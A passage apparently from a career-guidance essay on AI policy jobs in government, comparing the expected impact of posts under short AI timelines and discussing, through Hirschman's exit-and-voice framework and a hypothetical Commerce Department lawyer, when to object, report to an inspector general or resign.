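| Fast entrant, decision likely later | 30% × 40% = 12% | 1% | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Slow entrant, decision likely later | 50% × 50% = 25% | 4% | 1,000 | 10.0 |

These figures assume that the official always changes the decision for the better. If mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, the expected gain is 60 per cent lower for an official who is right 70 per cent of the time, and zero for one who is right half the time. At 70 per cent, the slow entrant's 10 points become 4, and the fast entrant's 3.2 become about 1.3. An alternative job worth 2 points would then beat every case except the slow entrant with a later decision.

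Anyone can make the total as large as they like by assuming higher stakes, so the method is better for comparing two posts than for showing that one of them is worth taking. Estimates of the chance of changing the decision are also mostly guesswork.

The table shows why beliefs about the speed of AI progress matter so much. 80,000 Hours recommends short degrees, fellowships or jobs in Congress to people who expect the key decisions within three to five years. A doctorate can take more than six years, and a slow rise through the civil service could take even longer.

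Experience is still valuable if timelines are short. When Covid arrived, long-time biosecurity specialists quickly became trusted advisers, and someone who had only started to study pandemics in March 2020 would have been too late. 80,000 Hours thinks it is often still worth spending some time building skills and contacts, unless a person is highly confident that AI matching human abilities is fairly likely by 2027. Anyone who holds that view in December 2026 has about a year, and federal hiring and a Top Secret clearance could easily take half of it, so a post available now is worth much more to them than a better one later.

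### Objecting, reporting and resigning

Officials who disagree with a decision can also influence it by how they respond. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that when an organisation gets worse, people can either leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman argued that criticism is more effective when leaders believe the critic might leave. He thought that officials who doubted the Vietnam War but never threatened to resign had become predictable, so their superiors could listen politely and carry on. He also noticed that leaving a government is never a complete exit. Unlike a customer who changes shops, an official who resigns over AI policy still has to live with the policy.

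A hypothetical Commerce Department lawyer sees the letter to Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June and thinks it goes beyond the law. The lawyer can object at once, citing the bureau's three opinions on cloud software. No other response is fast enough to affect the draft. The lawyer's risk depends partly on their post, since an agency can now dismiss employees in Schedule Policy/Career at will. An objection is more likely to succeed if it comes with an alternative, such as a letter limited to particular countries, because the secretary can then accept the objection without giving up the whole plan.

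Reporting to an inspector general would be a poor fit for this case. Whistleblower law mostly doesn't protect disagreement over policy, and the letter's legality was disputed. Mayer Brown reported that one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it. An investigation would also probably have lasted longer than the ban. Reporting works better when someone is hiding a fact. If a manager had altered CAISI's test results to justify the letter, an inspector general could have compared the records and established what happened.

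Resigning that evening would not have stopped the letter, and it would have removed someone who might have helped write the exemptions two weeks later. A public resignation can still be useful afterwards, because it shows Congress and the press that an expert thought the decision was wrong. But the lawyer would have to keep classified and privileged information secret, which could make it hard to explain why.

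An official who resigns without giving a reason communicates little by leaving. When Chris Fall left CAISI in July, Сизов reported that no reason had emerged. There is no evidence that he left in protest, but outsiders could not have known if he had.

The effect of resigning also depends on the replacement. If the next lawyer would approve anything the secretary wants, leaving removes an obstacle to the policy. If few people have the necessary skills, threatening to leave gives the official some bargaining power, but mostly before the decision, while the secretary still needs the work done.
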